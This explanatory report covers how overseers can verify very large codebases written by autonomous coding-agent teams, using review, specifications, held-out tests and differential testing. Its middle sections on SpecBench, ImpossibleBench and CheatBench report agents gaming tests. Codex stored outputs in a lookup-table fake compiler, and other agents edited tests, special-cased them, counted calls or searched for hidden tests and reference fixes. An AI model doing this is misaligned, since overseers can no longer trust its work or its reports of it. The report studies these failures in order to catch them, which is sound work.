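# Verifying large software systems written by autonomous coding agents when no human reads the code

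## What does it mean to verify software that nobody has read?

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what it should. Programmers have long relied on testing, in which they run the program on chosen inputs and check the results, and code review, in which they read one another's code before accepting it. Review is especially valuable because the reader sees the instructions themselves, including those that no test exercised.

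AI models now write code faster than people can read it. A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and repairs code over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent team is several coding agents working in parallel on one codebase, the full source text of a program. The overseer is the person or organisation that decides whether to accept and release what the agents built. An overseer who can't read the code needs another basis for that decision.

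### A compiler in two weeks

One well-documented case is Claude's C Compiler, or CCC. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into instructions a processor can execute. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Claude's maker, Anthropic, set 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. He published the account on 5 February 2026 (date from Ars Technica, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, 2026).

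Each agent worked in its own sealed-off environment on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a loop started a new session. No agent coordinated the others, and Carlini mostly left each one to pick the next obvious problem.

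After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees, the team had written 100,000 lines of Rust. CCC can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and Carlini reports a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. However, it still uses GCC, an established free compiler, for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors. The code it generates is less efficient than the code GCC generates with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke features that had worked before.

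InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes critics who complained mainly that a human engineer kept redesigning the tests and unblocking the agents, and that the model had trained on the kind of code it was reproducing. Both complaints seem fair. The training limits what CCC shows about software with no precedent, but the human involvement matters more for verification. Carlini's account confirms that involvement, since he put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received (GCC served as a judge for part of the work). He used his judgement to decide what counted as working. He looked at the Rust closely enough to call its quality reasonable, but he reports no line-by-line review.

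Carlini, who used to break into companies' products as a penetration tester, was uneasy about the result. He warns that when nobody supervises the agents as they work, people can see the tests pass and assume the software is finished, which it seldom is. He calls programmers releasing software they have never personally verified "a real concern". He had reason to worry about CCC, since testers later found faults in it by feeding it randomly generated programs.

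CCC's shortcomings show what agents could do in early 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. A program of 100,000 lines is also no longer large. Weeks before CCC, the start-up Cursor had a swarm of agents write a web browser. They produced over a million lines in close to a week, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive would say only that the browser "kind of works". By November, seven apps in ArtCraft, a suite started by coding agents, averaged about half a million lines six weeks after their first commits, and two had reached roughly 900,000. *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (Rupture Brief Tech, 2026) notes that each app had also drawn around 300 contributors, so agents can't be credited with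 all the code.

### How long it would take to read

Studies suggest that a person can read at most a few hundred lines of code an hour and still notice what is wrong with it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had followed a process that includes reviewing their own work. They found 200 lines an hour or less to be an effective rate, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still gives the same ceiling. A ten-month study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco put the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of no more than 60 to 90 minutes, and concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, that study came from the vendor of the review tool Cisco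 was using.

At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours to read CCC, or 167 working days, assuming they can concentrate this hard for three hours a day. Finishing in the two weeks the agents took would require seventeen reviewers working from the first day, about one for every agent. Even at 500 lines an hour, the review would take 200 hours. Reviewing the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, would be even less feasible. 凤凰网's *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026) reports that agents added 1,009,257 lines in 11 days, which is about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night.

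The 500 hours of review would also miss many defects. At the recommended rate, Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers found only a little more than half of the defects in the code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. Its author, de Moura, is an architect of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and so has an interest in an alternative to code review, but the example is fair. Reading the code never guaranteed correctness, but it was one of several sources of evidence, and the overseer of a large agent team has to manage without most of that reading.

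Some teams already build software without people reading most of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI that reached about a million lines in five months, none of them typed by a person. Three engineers ran the agents at first, and seven later. At 200 lines an hour, reading a million lines takes 5,000 hours, about twice the 2,400 or so that three people working full time have in five months. The team made human review optional and handed nearly all of it to other agents. StrongDM, a company whose AI team was building software to manage user permissions, went further and banned people from reviewing code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, found the ban startling for security software and asked how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests.

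In more conventional organisations the change is gradual. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the average code change there grew by 105.9% in lines in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so the average developer now submits roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within a day is falling. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers leave fewer comments per thousand lines than before, on both human-written and AI-written changes. This is only weak evidence that reviewers are paying less attention, since cleaner code could also lead to fewer comments.

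*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring people to read all the code limits the agents' output to the speed of human review. Having one model approve what another has written avoids this limit, but the paper notes that it is then unclear what independent evidence remains.

In AI safety research, scalable oversight means methods for using limited human effort to judge AI work that is too large or too hard to judge directly. Unread software is an example of work that is too large, and it is unusually concrete because a person can at least run it and see what happens.

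### What a program has to be right about

A specification is a statement, in prose or in logic, of what a program must do. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods in the 1990s, showed why meeting a specification is not enough for a program to count as verified. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic matters such as what it means to refine a requirement. They concluded that requirements describe the world outside the computer. A customer who orders a lift controller wants the lift to come when someone presses the button, and does not care what the controller's memory contains.

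Four things are then in play: the program P, its specification S, the assumptions W about the world in which the program will run, and the requirement R, which is what people want to be true of that world. Two relations connect them:

P satisfies S

S, W ⊢ R

The second line means that R follows logically from S and W alone. If both lines hold and W is true, people get what they asked for. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E, for environment, instead of W, and requires that S mention only events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as a sensor switching on.

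Jackson's lift example has enough numbers to show how each part can fail. Suppose the requirement is that a rising lift stops within 0.25 inches of the floor the passenger chose. The assumptions are that a floor's sensor turns on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor and turns off when it is 0.25 inches above, and that the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Under the specification, the controller switches the motor off as soon as the chosen floor's sensor turns on. The lift then stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which meets the requirement.

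If the program has a bug and reads the sensor one floor too low, the passenger for the fourth floor gets out at the third because P does not satisfy S. If the program is correct but the brakes have worn until the lift rises 14 inches after the motor stops, the lift halts 5.75 inches too high. The program still meets its specification, but W is false. If the brakes are sound but the specification requires the motor to switch off when the sensor turns off rather than on, the lift stops 8.25 inches too high. The program and brakes both work correctly, but R does not follow from S and W. The two relations cannot express a further failure, in which R itself is incomplete. Perhaps nobody thought to require that the doors stay shut while the lift is moving, and only people can notice that omission.

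Most of what programmers call verification concerns the first line, whether the program P satisfies the specification S. A team could run the lift program on ten million simulated journeys and learn nothing about the brakes unless someone had measured them to build the simulator. Jackson warns that software may satisfy its specification while the results "may be disastrous", and an agent that implements a bad specification quickly and accurately will produce those results sooner.

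### The oracle problem

Checking P against S still requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function answers no for 1900, the oracle can confirm the answer using the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Generating millions of inputs is easy but doesn't solve this problem.

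An oracle can accept faulty behaviour or reject correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues define these errors by comparing a real oracle D with an imaginary one, G, that is always right. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every behaviour a, which means that everything it accepts is correct. An oracle that is not sound lets faults through. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every a, which means that it accepts everything correct. If it is incomplete, it raises false alarms, which somebody has to spend time investigating. In general no oracle can be both sound and complete. False alarms are also a serious problem for an overseer with little time, since a method that produces a thousand reports a day, most of them spurious, still leaves too much to read.

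Mughal and Bilal also ask what justifies an oracle's verdict, which matters a good deal when agents write the tests. The justification might be a written specification, a separate program, a person's opinion, or only what a language model absorbed in training. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, all about oracles that involve language models, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. The weakness of this is easiest to see when the code itself is the authority. If an agent runs its new leap-year function, sees it wrongly answer "yes" for 1900, and records "yes" as the expected result, the test will catch later changes to that answer but not the original mistake.

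### Why compilers come first

Programmers have taken testing without reading furthest with compilers, and the oracle problem helps to explain why. The C language has a published standard, which serves as a detailed specification that the compiler's author did not write. The standard sets no required result for some actions, such as adding one to the largest signed integer, which testers call undefined behaviour. C also has several independent compilers, so when two produce different results for a program whose meaning the standard fixes, at least one is wrong. Compiling a small program takes a fraction of a second, anyone can repeat the run, and a failed test hurts no one.

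A compiler also depends very little on the world outside the computer. Jackson observes that a programmer can, for practical purposes, trust the manual's description of how the computer behaves, whereas no such manual exists for lifts and passengers. A compiler's W therefore consists mostly of a processor manual, and its R is close to its S.

Compiler writers also had a strong reason to look hard for faults, because the worst ones are silent. A miscompilation occurs when a compiler, without warning, produces a program that behaves in a way the source code does not allow. Suppose a compiler replaces division by 8 with a faster operation, shifting the number's bits three places to the right. Both give 2 for 17, but for −9, C requires −1 and the usual shift gives −2. The program does not crash, and a programmer looking for the error will find nothing wrong in the source code.

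Much of what agents build has fewer of these advantages. The OpenAI team's product had no published standard to meet and no rival program built to the same specification, so the team's engineers had to turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria themselves.

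## Why is a passing test suite weak evidence?

The agents that built CCC worked in a loop, changing the code, running the tests and trying again if any failed. This loop is a good way to get a program that passes the tests, but that program may still not meet the specification.

A test suite lists a finite number of inputs and the expected result for each. Suppose the tests for a leap-year function check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year passes all four, as do many other wrong functions. The tests are useful if a programmer writes the function from the rule and runs them afterwards, because a function based on a misunderstanding of the rule would probably fail one. They are much less useful if an agent keeps changing the function until all four pass.

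Suppose, as an illustration, that half of all first attempts at a program are correct, that correct programs always pass the tests, and that faulty ones pass 10% of the time. A program that passes then has a 91% chance of being correct. Now suppose agents rework the faulty programs until 90% of them pass, without making any of them correct. A passing program then has only a 53% chance of being correct, barely above the 50% chance before testing. In practice, many of the repairs would fix real faults, so passing the tests would remain stronger evidence than in this example.

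Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing the task. A passing test suite is even weaker evidence when the agents wrote the tests themselves.

### Features that work only on their own

Programmers often write tests that check one feature at a time, and a program can pass them all and still be unusable. For example, a small SQL database might have one table that lists employees (Ana and Ben in department 1, Cleo in department 2) and another that names the departments (1 is Sales, 2 is Legal). An agent has written separate code for each of three SQL features.

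| Query | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| JOIN: list each employee with their department's name | Ana Sales, Ben Sales, Cleo Legal | Correct |
| GROUP BY: count the employees under each department number | 1 has two, 2 has one | Correct |
| HAVING: keep only the department numbers with more than one employee | 1 has two | Correct |
| All three: count the employees under each department name, and keep names with more than one | Sales has two | Error: no such column |

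The GROUP BY code looks for columns only in the employees table, but the department names are in the other table. None of the first three tests requires it to look there. The last query adds no new requirement, because SQL lets people combine these features, and they routinely do.

Writing a test for every combination of features quickly becomes impractical. A program with 20 features needs 20 tests to cover them individually, but it has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 sets of three.

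### Measuring the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents produce programs like this on 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, which takes about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, which takes about 110,000. For each task, the agents received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests from the agents, 93 on average. These held-out tests come from the same specification, but most of them combine features as a user might. Every task has a reference implementation that passes both sets, so no test was impossible.

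They define the gap for a program c as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. One agent's SQL database failed in much the same way as the example above. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Across about 2,000 runs, most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores were almost useless for telling good programs from bad. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how it searched for a solution.

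Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27, and gives it as the growth at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grew. The fit is weak, though, with an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues point out that some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide neatly into parts.

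The trend supports a warning that the worst failures get worse as projects grow. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But an overseer can't use the trend to predict the gap for a particular project. Extending it to a system of a million lines would be guesswork, because the largest reference program was about a ninth of that size and no gap can exceed 100 points.

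The comparison also has a confounder, because the longer tasks had far fewer tests per line of code. The nine shortest tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the eight longest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from thinner testing rather than from size itself.

Adding tests did not reliably narrow the gap, though. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

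Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, but even the highest-scoring model had one. All of these models predate June 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

Longer searches did not remove the gap either, and in several set-ups the worst cases became more severe. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to the paper, shows this more clearly. Agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. They could see how fast each piece ran on its own, but not whether it made a whole training job faster. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

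In the most striking case in SpecBench, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a C "compiler" that did not compile its input. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. When given a program, the compiler looked up its text in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

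Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the search kept the candidate that scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the fake.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

Δ can be positive even when the agent hasn't gamed the tests, although Zhao and colleagues call it the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign of gaming. Suppose an honest programmer's features each work 95% of the time, independently of one another. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs three of them passes only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), which is a gap of nine points.

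The researchers' own inspection of the programs supports this objection. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that did not work together or had missed unusual cases. The researchers accept that the SQL database was not a deliberate hack.

CCC is an even clearer example. The researchers ran it on their C compiler tests, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The visible tests had played no part in CCC's development, so the agents that wrote it could hardly have gamed them. Those agents had worked against GCC's "torture" suite, a large collection of C test programs. About half of the held-out tests came from that suite, which, if anything, would have raised the held-out score and narrowed the gap. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid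 programs. For example, CCC accepted a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, and a "break" statement outside any loop. The paper attributes this to the torture suite, which checks only that valid programs run correctly. On valid programs that combined features, CCC passed over 97% of the tests. Accepting invalid programs is a real fault in CCC, but "reward hacking" is a misleading name for it.

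The gap therefore measures different things depending on why the program failed. For the lookup table, it measures how much of the score came from the trick, which was all of it. For the SQL database, it measures how much worse the program does when users combine features. In both cases the visible score overstates how well the program meets its specification, and an overseer needs to know this before deciding whether to release the program, whatever the cause. The cause matters more in deciding what to do next. An agent that left work unfinished may need better tests or a stronger model, but neither will necessarily stop an agent that exploits whatever tests it can see.

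A gap of zero does not guarantee quality either. Some of the C compilers in the study had no gap because they did not work at all.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

To measure gaming separately from unfinished work, researchers need tests that an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tests by changing existing ones so that they contradict the specification. For example, if the specification asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, the altered test might require it to return false for 7. A second version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the function would have to return two different answers for the same input.

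The agents were told to follow the specification, to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Because each task included a test that conflicted with the specification, any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems in open-source projects. On short, self-contained programming puzzles with one altered test, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

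Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything. A few wrote functions that counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks.

When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, but less on the realistic tasks than on the puzzles.

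Contradictory tests are an odd situation, and Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent may reasonably repair a broken test and say so, which ImpossibleBench counts as cheating. The objection applies most to the Claude models, which usually edited the tests, but it doesn't excuse code that secretly counts function calls.

Later Claude models still cheated often on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote CCC, cheated 45% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. Instructions not to hack lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20%. AllThings.How also reports 45% for Opus 4.7, falling to 12.5% with such instructions. The tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these rates are not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

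For newer models the closest evidence is CheatBench, by Phan and colleagues (September 2026), which tests something slightly different. In its software task, an agent has to fix a fault in a project whose stored history contains the official fix, and CheatBench counts any attempt to look for that fix. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never tried to look, Claude Fable 5.1 tried on 10% of tasks, and Kimi K3 tried on 53%. Good behaviour on this kind of task did not carry over to others. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of a timed calculation test that it was supposed to complete without code or the answer key. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the particular opportunities they planted.

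### What holding tests back achieves

Held-out tests deal with both problems fairly well. An agent can't memorise answers to tests it has never seen, and it can't stop work as soon as those tests pass. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the solvable tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Read-only access to the tests restored most of that performance, though the agents could still cheat in other ways. A sensible compromise is to let the agents see one set of tests and keep another for deciding whether to release the software. StrongDM, for instance, hides some of its test scenarios from the agents that write its code.

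Hidden tests have to be out of agents' reach, because agents look for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a check for attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside a task's own materials. On the training tasks that recent models had in common, the check flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Attempts that earned a reward were far rarer, at about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 on a large group of coding tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which sets very long software tasks, found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of 20 tasks, but none that earned a reward. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as much computation as honest work, so an agent has something to gain by trying. *ProgramBench* (2026), which has agents rebuild existing programs, reports that the three stronger models cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks when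 they had internet access, mostly by looking up the original source code, even though their instructions forbade cheating.

Hiding tests does not help if the people who wrote them forgot a requirement. If the held-out C tests had also left out invalid programs, CCC would have scored over 97% and the fault would have gone undetected.

Held-out tests also become weaker evidence when they are reused. If the overseer sends the agents a list of failures and reruns the tests after the repairs, the agents are now working to pass those tests, just as they did with the visible ones. An agent like the one that built the lookup table could add the new answers to it. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Those agents could see the tests, so the figures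 are only a rough guide to what happens with hidden ones.

Even if an overseer reveals no details of the held-out tests, using the scores to choose between programs makes them weaker evidence. For example, an overseer might have 20 programs, each of which would pass 80% of all the tests anyone could write. The overseer runs 100 randomly chosen tests on each program and releases the one with the highest score. If the programs' failures are independent, the winner will score about 87% on average through luck alone, although it is no better than the rest. On a new set of tests, it would score about 80%.

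Zhao and colleagues never returned held-out results to their agents, so their figures show how well such tests work before agents have learned anything from them. To keep that advantage, an overseer who wants to show the agents a failed test must first retire it from the held-out set, then write a replacement and work out its correct answer.

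## How can a second program judge the first?

Someone has to work out the correct answer for every new held-out test, which limits how many tests an overseer can use. A second program that does the same job can supply the answers instead. In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should agree and investigates every disagreement, so nobody needs to know the correct output in advance.

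*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker Digital used the method on C compilers. McKeeman presents it as a way to save people the work of designing tests and judging the results by using a great deal of computer time.

### From a disagreement to a bug report

A generator first writes a random C program. (Csmith and YARPGen are later generators of this kind.) Each compiler translates it, and the translated programs run and print the values of their variables. A script then compares the results and discards the test if they all match. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, or if the outputs differ, the script keeps the test as evidence of a possible bug. If a comparison compiler crashes, it discards the test, because Digital's team wasn't trying to debug those compilers.

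The random programs were typically 500 to 600 lines long, and few developers would want to search one for a bug, so a second script shrank them. It made a small change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and ran the test again. If the problem was still there, the script kept the change. Otherwise, it undid it. It cycled through 23 kinds of change until none helped. This often took 10,000 compilations or more, but it usually left only a few lines. One short expression that exposed a bug was `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which should equal 1 for every integer x.

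Finally, a person removed duplicates from the shortened tests, since the same bug keeps turning up until somebody fixes it. Digital's developers did not welcome the reports. McKeeman recommends the method mainly for software with few known faults, because a team that already has many bugs to fix gains little from hearing about more. This matters less when agents do the repairs, although CCC's agents often broke working features while fixing others.

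### When two correct compilers disagree

A disagreement between two C compilers is not always a bug. Consider this function:

```c
int next_is_bigger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

On most computers the largest value an `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program calls the function with that number. One compiler generates an ordinary addition, which wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so the comparison is false and the function returns 0. Another compiler simplifies the comparison to "true", so the function always returns 1. This simplification is valid whenever the addition stays in range, and the C standard allows any result when it doesn't, because the behaviour is then undefined. Both compilers are correct, so reporting the difference would be a false alarm.

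McKeeman's team filtered out many of these cases automatically. Whenever two outputs differed, the generator regenerated the test, replacing each arithmetic operator with a call to a function that checked the numbers first. The function for shifting bits, for example, checked that the distance was at least zero and less than the number of bits in an integer. If a check failed, the script discarded the test. This removes only the kinds of undefined behaviour that somebody has written a check for.

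Other harmless differences have to be handled separately. The C standard doesn't fix the wording of error messages, so they are hard to compare. The team printed only a few digits of fractional numbers to hide differences in rounding, but this could also hide small real errors.

### What a disagreement proves

Suppose that two programs, A and B, always give the same output for the same input, and that the specification allows exactly one right answer each time. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Let d be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let e_A and e_B be the shares on which each is wrong. Then

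e_A + e_B ≥ d

The exact relation shows what the comparison misses. Let t be the share of inputs on which both programs are wrong but give different answers, and s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

e_A + e_B = d + t + 2s

The tester can measure d, but not t or s. If A and B disagree on 300 of 10,000 inputs, d is 3%, and all of these cases would look the same to the tester:

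| What is really happening | d | e_A | e_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is always right | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Each is wrong on 150 inputs, never the same ones | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| As in the row above, but both also give the same wrong answer on 500 more inputs | 3% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

At least one of the programs must be wrong on 1.5% of the inputs or more, but the comparison can't show which one. The comparison also sets no upper limit on either program's errors. Two leap-year functions that both treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year will agree on all years, but both will be wrong about 1700, 1800 and 1900. A third, correct function would reveal the problem, but a majority vote would still pick the wrong answer. McKeeman suggests scoring competing compilers by majority, while allowing those outvoted to prove the majority wrong.

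An upper limit requires outside knowledge about one of the programs. If A is wrong on an input, either it disagrees with B or B is wrong too, so e_A can't be more than d + e_B. If an overseer has good reason to think that a reference implementation is wrong on at most 0.01% of inputs, and a new program disagrees with it on 0.1%, the new program is wrong on between 0.09% and 0.11%. These figures hold only for the mix of inputs tested.

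### Finding CCC's faults with GCC

Carlini used GCC in a different way when the agents building CCC got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test or small project. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If CCC had compiled 64 files and got one wrong, switching half of the suspect files to GCC each time would identify the bad one in six rounds. Agents could now look for different bugs in different files, and eventually CCC could compile all the files.

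Some pairs of files worked when CCC compiled either one but failed when it compiled both. This could happen if CCC's less efficient code used extra memory in both files and only the combined amount exceeded a limit. Halving can't find such a pair once its two files fall in different halves, because each half then works on its own. Carlini therefore used delta debugging, a systematic way of removing parts while the failure remains. Suppose the suspects are files 1 to 4 and the kernel fails only when CCC compiles both 1 and 3. Switching file 2 or file 4 to GCC doesn't fix the kernel, so neither matters. Switching either file 1 or file 3 does fix it, so both contribute to the failure.

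GCC supplied working parts here, and the test was whether the kernel worked. A file that CCC had compiled wrongly would still pass if the kernel never ran the faulty instructions during the test. The method also works only if one program can combine the two compilers' output. An overseer replacing an old system could test new modules the same way, by running them alongside old ones, if the two are interchangeable.

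### The old version as the reference

A team rewriting a program can use the old version as a reference for judging the new one. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of a program on the same input.

The web browser Ladybird provides an unusually strict example. Its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part turns a JavaScript program into a tree that represents its structure, and then into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling (2026) reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of the several months he would have needed by hand. He directed the agents closely, with hundreds of small prompts, so they were not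 working autonomously.

Kling required the two versions to produce identical trees and identical bytecode, byte for byte. Two correct compilers can produce different bytecode for the same program, so this is stricter than comparing what the compiled programs do. It also makes the results easy to judge, since any difference counts as a failure. But the Rust code had to imitate details of the C++ code that don't affect correctness. Before the port, Kling also had to change the C++ version, which numbered variables in an order that could vary between runs.

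The port caused no new failures in 52,898 tests from test262, a standard JavaScript test suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and checking each other's output. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, says that being able to compare output with a trusted implementation makes work with coding agents "much more of a safe bet".

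The evidence is strong, but the comparison had gaps. Until 1 March, a week after the announcement, the side-by-side mode compared the bytecode of top-level code but not of functions, which the engine compiles later, when it needs them. Kling also had to fix a Rust parser that could take twice as long for each extra level of nested brackets. The C++ parser had a shortcut to avoid this. Comparing trees would not reveal the problem, because a slow parser can still produce the right tree. Another early fix stopped a crash on a valid but unusual combination of JavaScript features.

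Ladybird (2026) reported in March that it had deleted the old C++ version, about 20,000 lines of code. This made the engine easier to maintain but removed the reference for checking the new version. The same month, the project rewrote its engine for searching text patterns with a new design and imported test suites from two other browser engines to check it.

### Comparing several attempts at the same program

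If no second program exists, an overseer can ask a model to write several and see whether they agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied how well this works. They define a model's incoherence on a task, I, as the probability that two programs it writes for the task give different outputs on a random input. Its error, E, is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. Both programs come from the same model, so on average they have the same error rate, and the bound on disagreement becomes

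I ≤ 2E

The researchers tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on two collections of short Python tasks: 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers compared on 1,000 generated inputs. They used the benchmarks' own solutions to measure the true error.

| Average across the 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
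| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Share of tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks where no disagreement appeared | 19% | 5% |
| Correlation between incoherence and error across tasks | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Disagreement between programs exposed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, without anyone supplying a correct answer. But agreement was weak evidence of correctness. On MBPP, programs that showed no disagreement were still wrong 19% of the time. The incoherence of 12% on MBPP guarantees an error of at least 6%, but the true error was five times that.

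Some of that error may come from the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models in the study, had an error of 30% on MBPP, whose tasks are mostly basic. This suggests that some task descriptions are too vague to determine the expected answer. Ambiguity also weakens Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method never raises false alarms, which holds only if each task has one right answer. If a description allows two, correct programs can disagree, as correct compilers do on undefined behaviour.

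Incoherence worked much better for comparing models than for judging their work on a single task. Ranking the 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

With GPT-4o on MBPP, writing more programs raised the detection rate from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. A setting that made the model's programs more varied also helped, but using ten times as many inputs raised the rate by only three percentage points. This suggests that many of the missed errors were mistakes the programs shared, which more inputs can't reveal.

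Valentin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to more complex tasks. The cost does grow, since ten versions of CCC would have cost nearly $200,000. Incoherence also describes a model's programs on average, while an overseer has to judge a particular one.

### When the reference is wrong or missing

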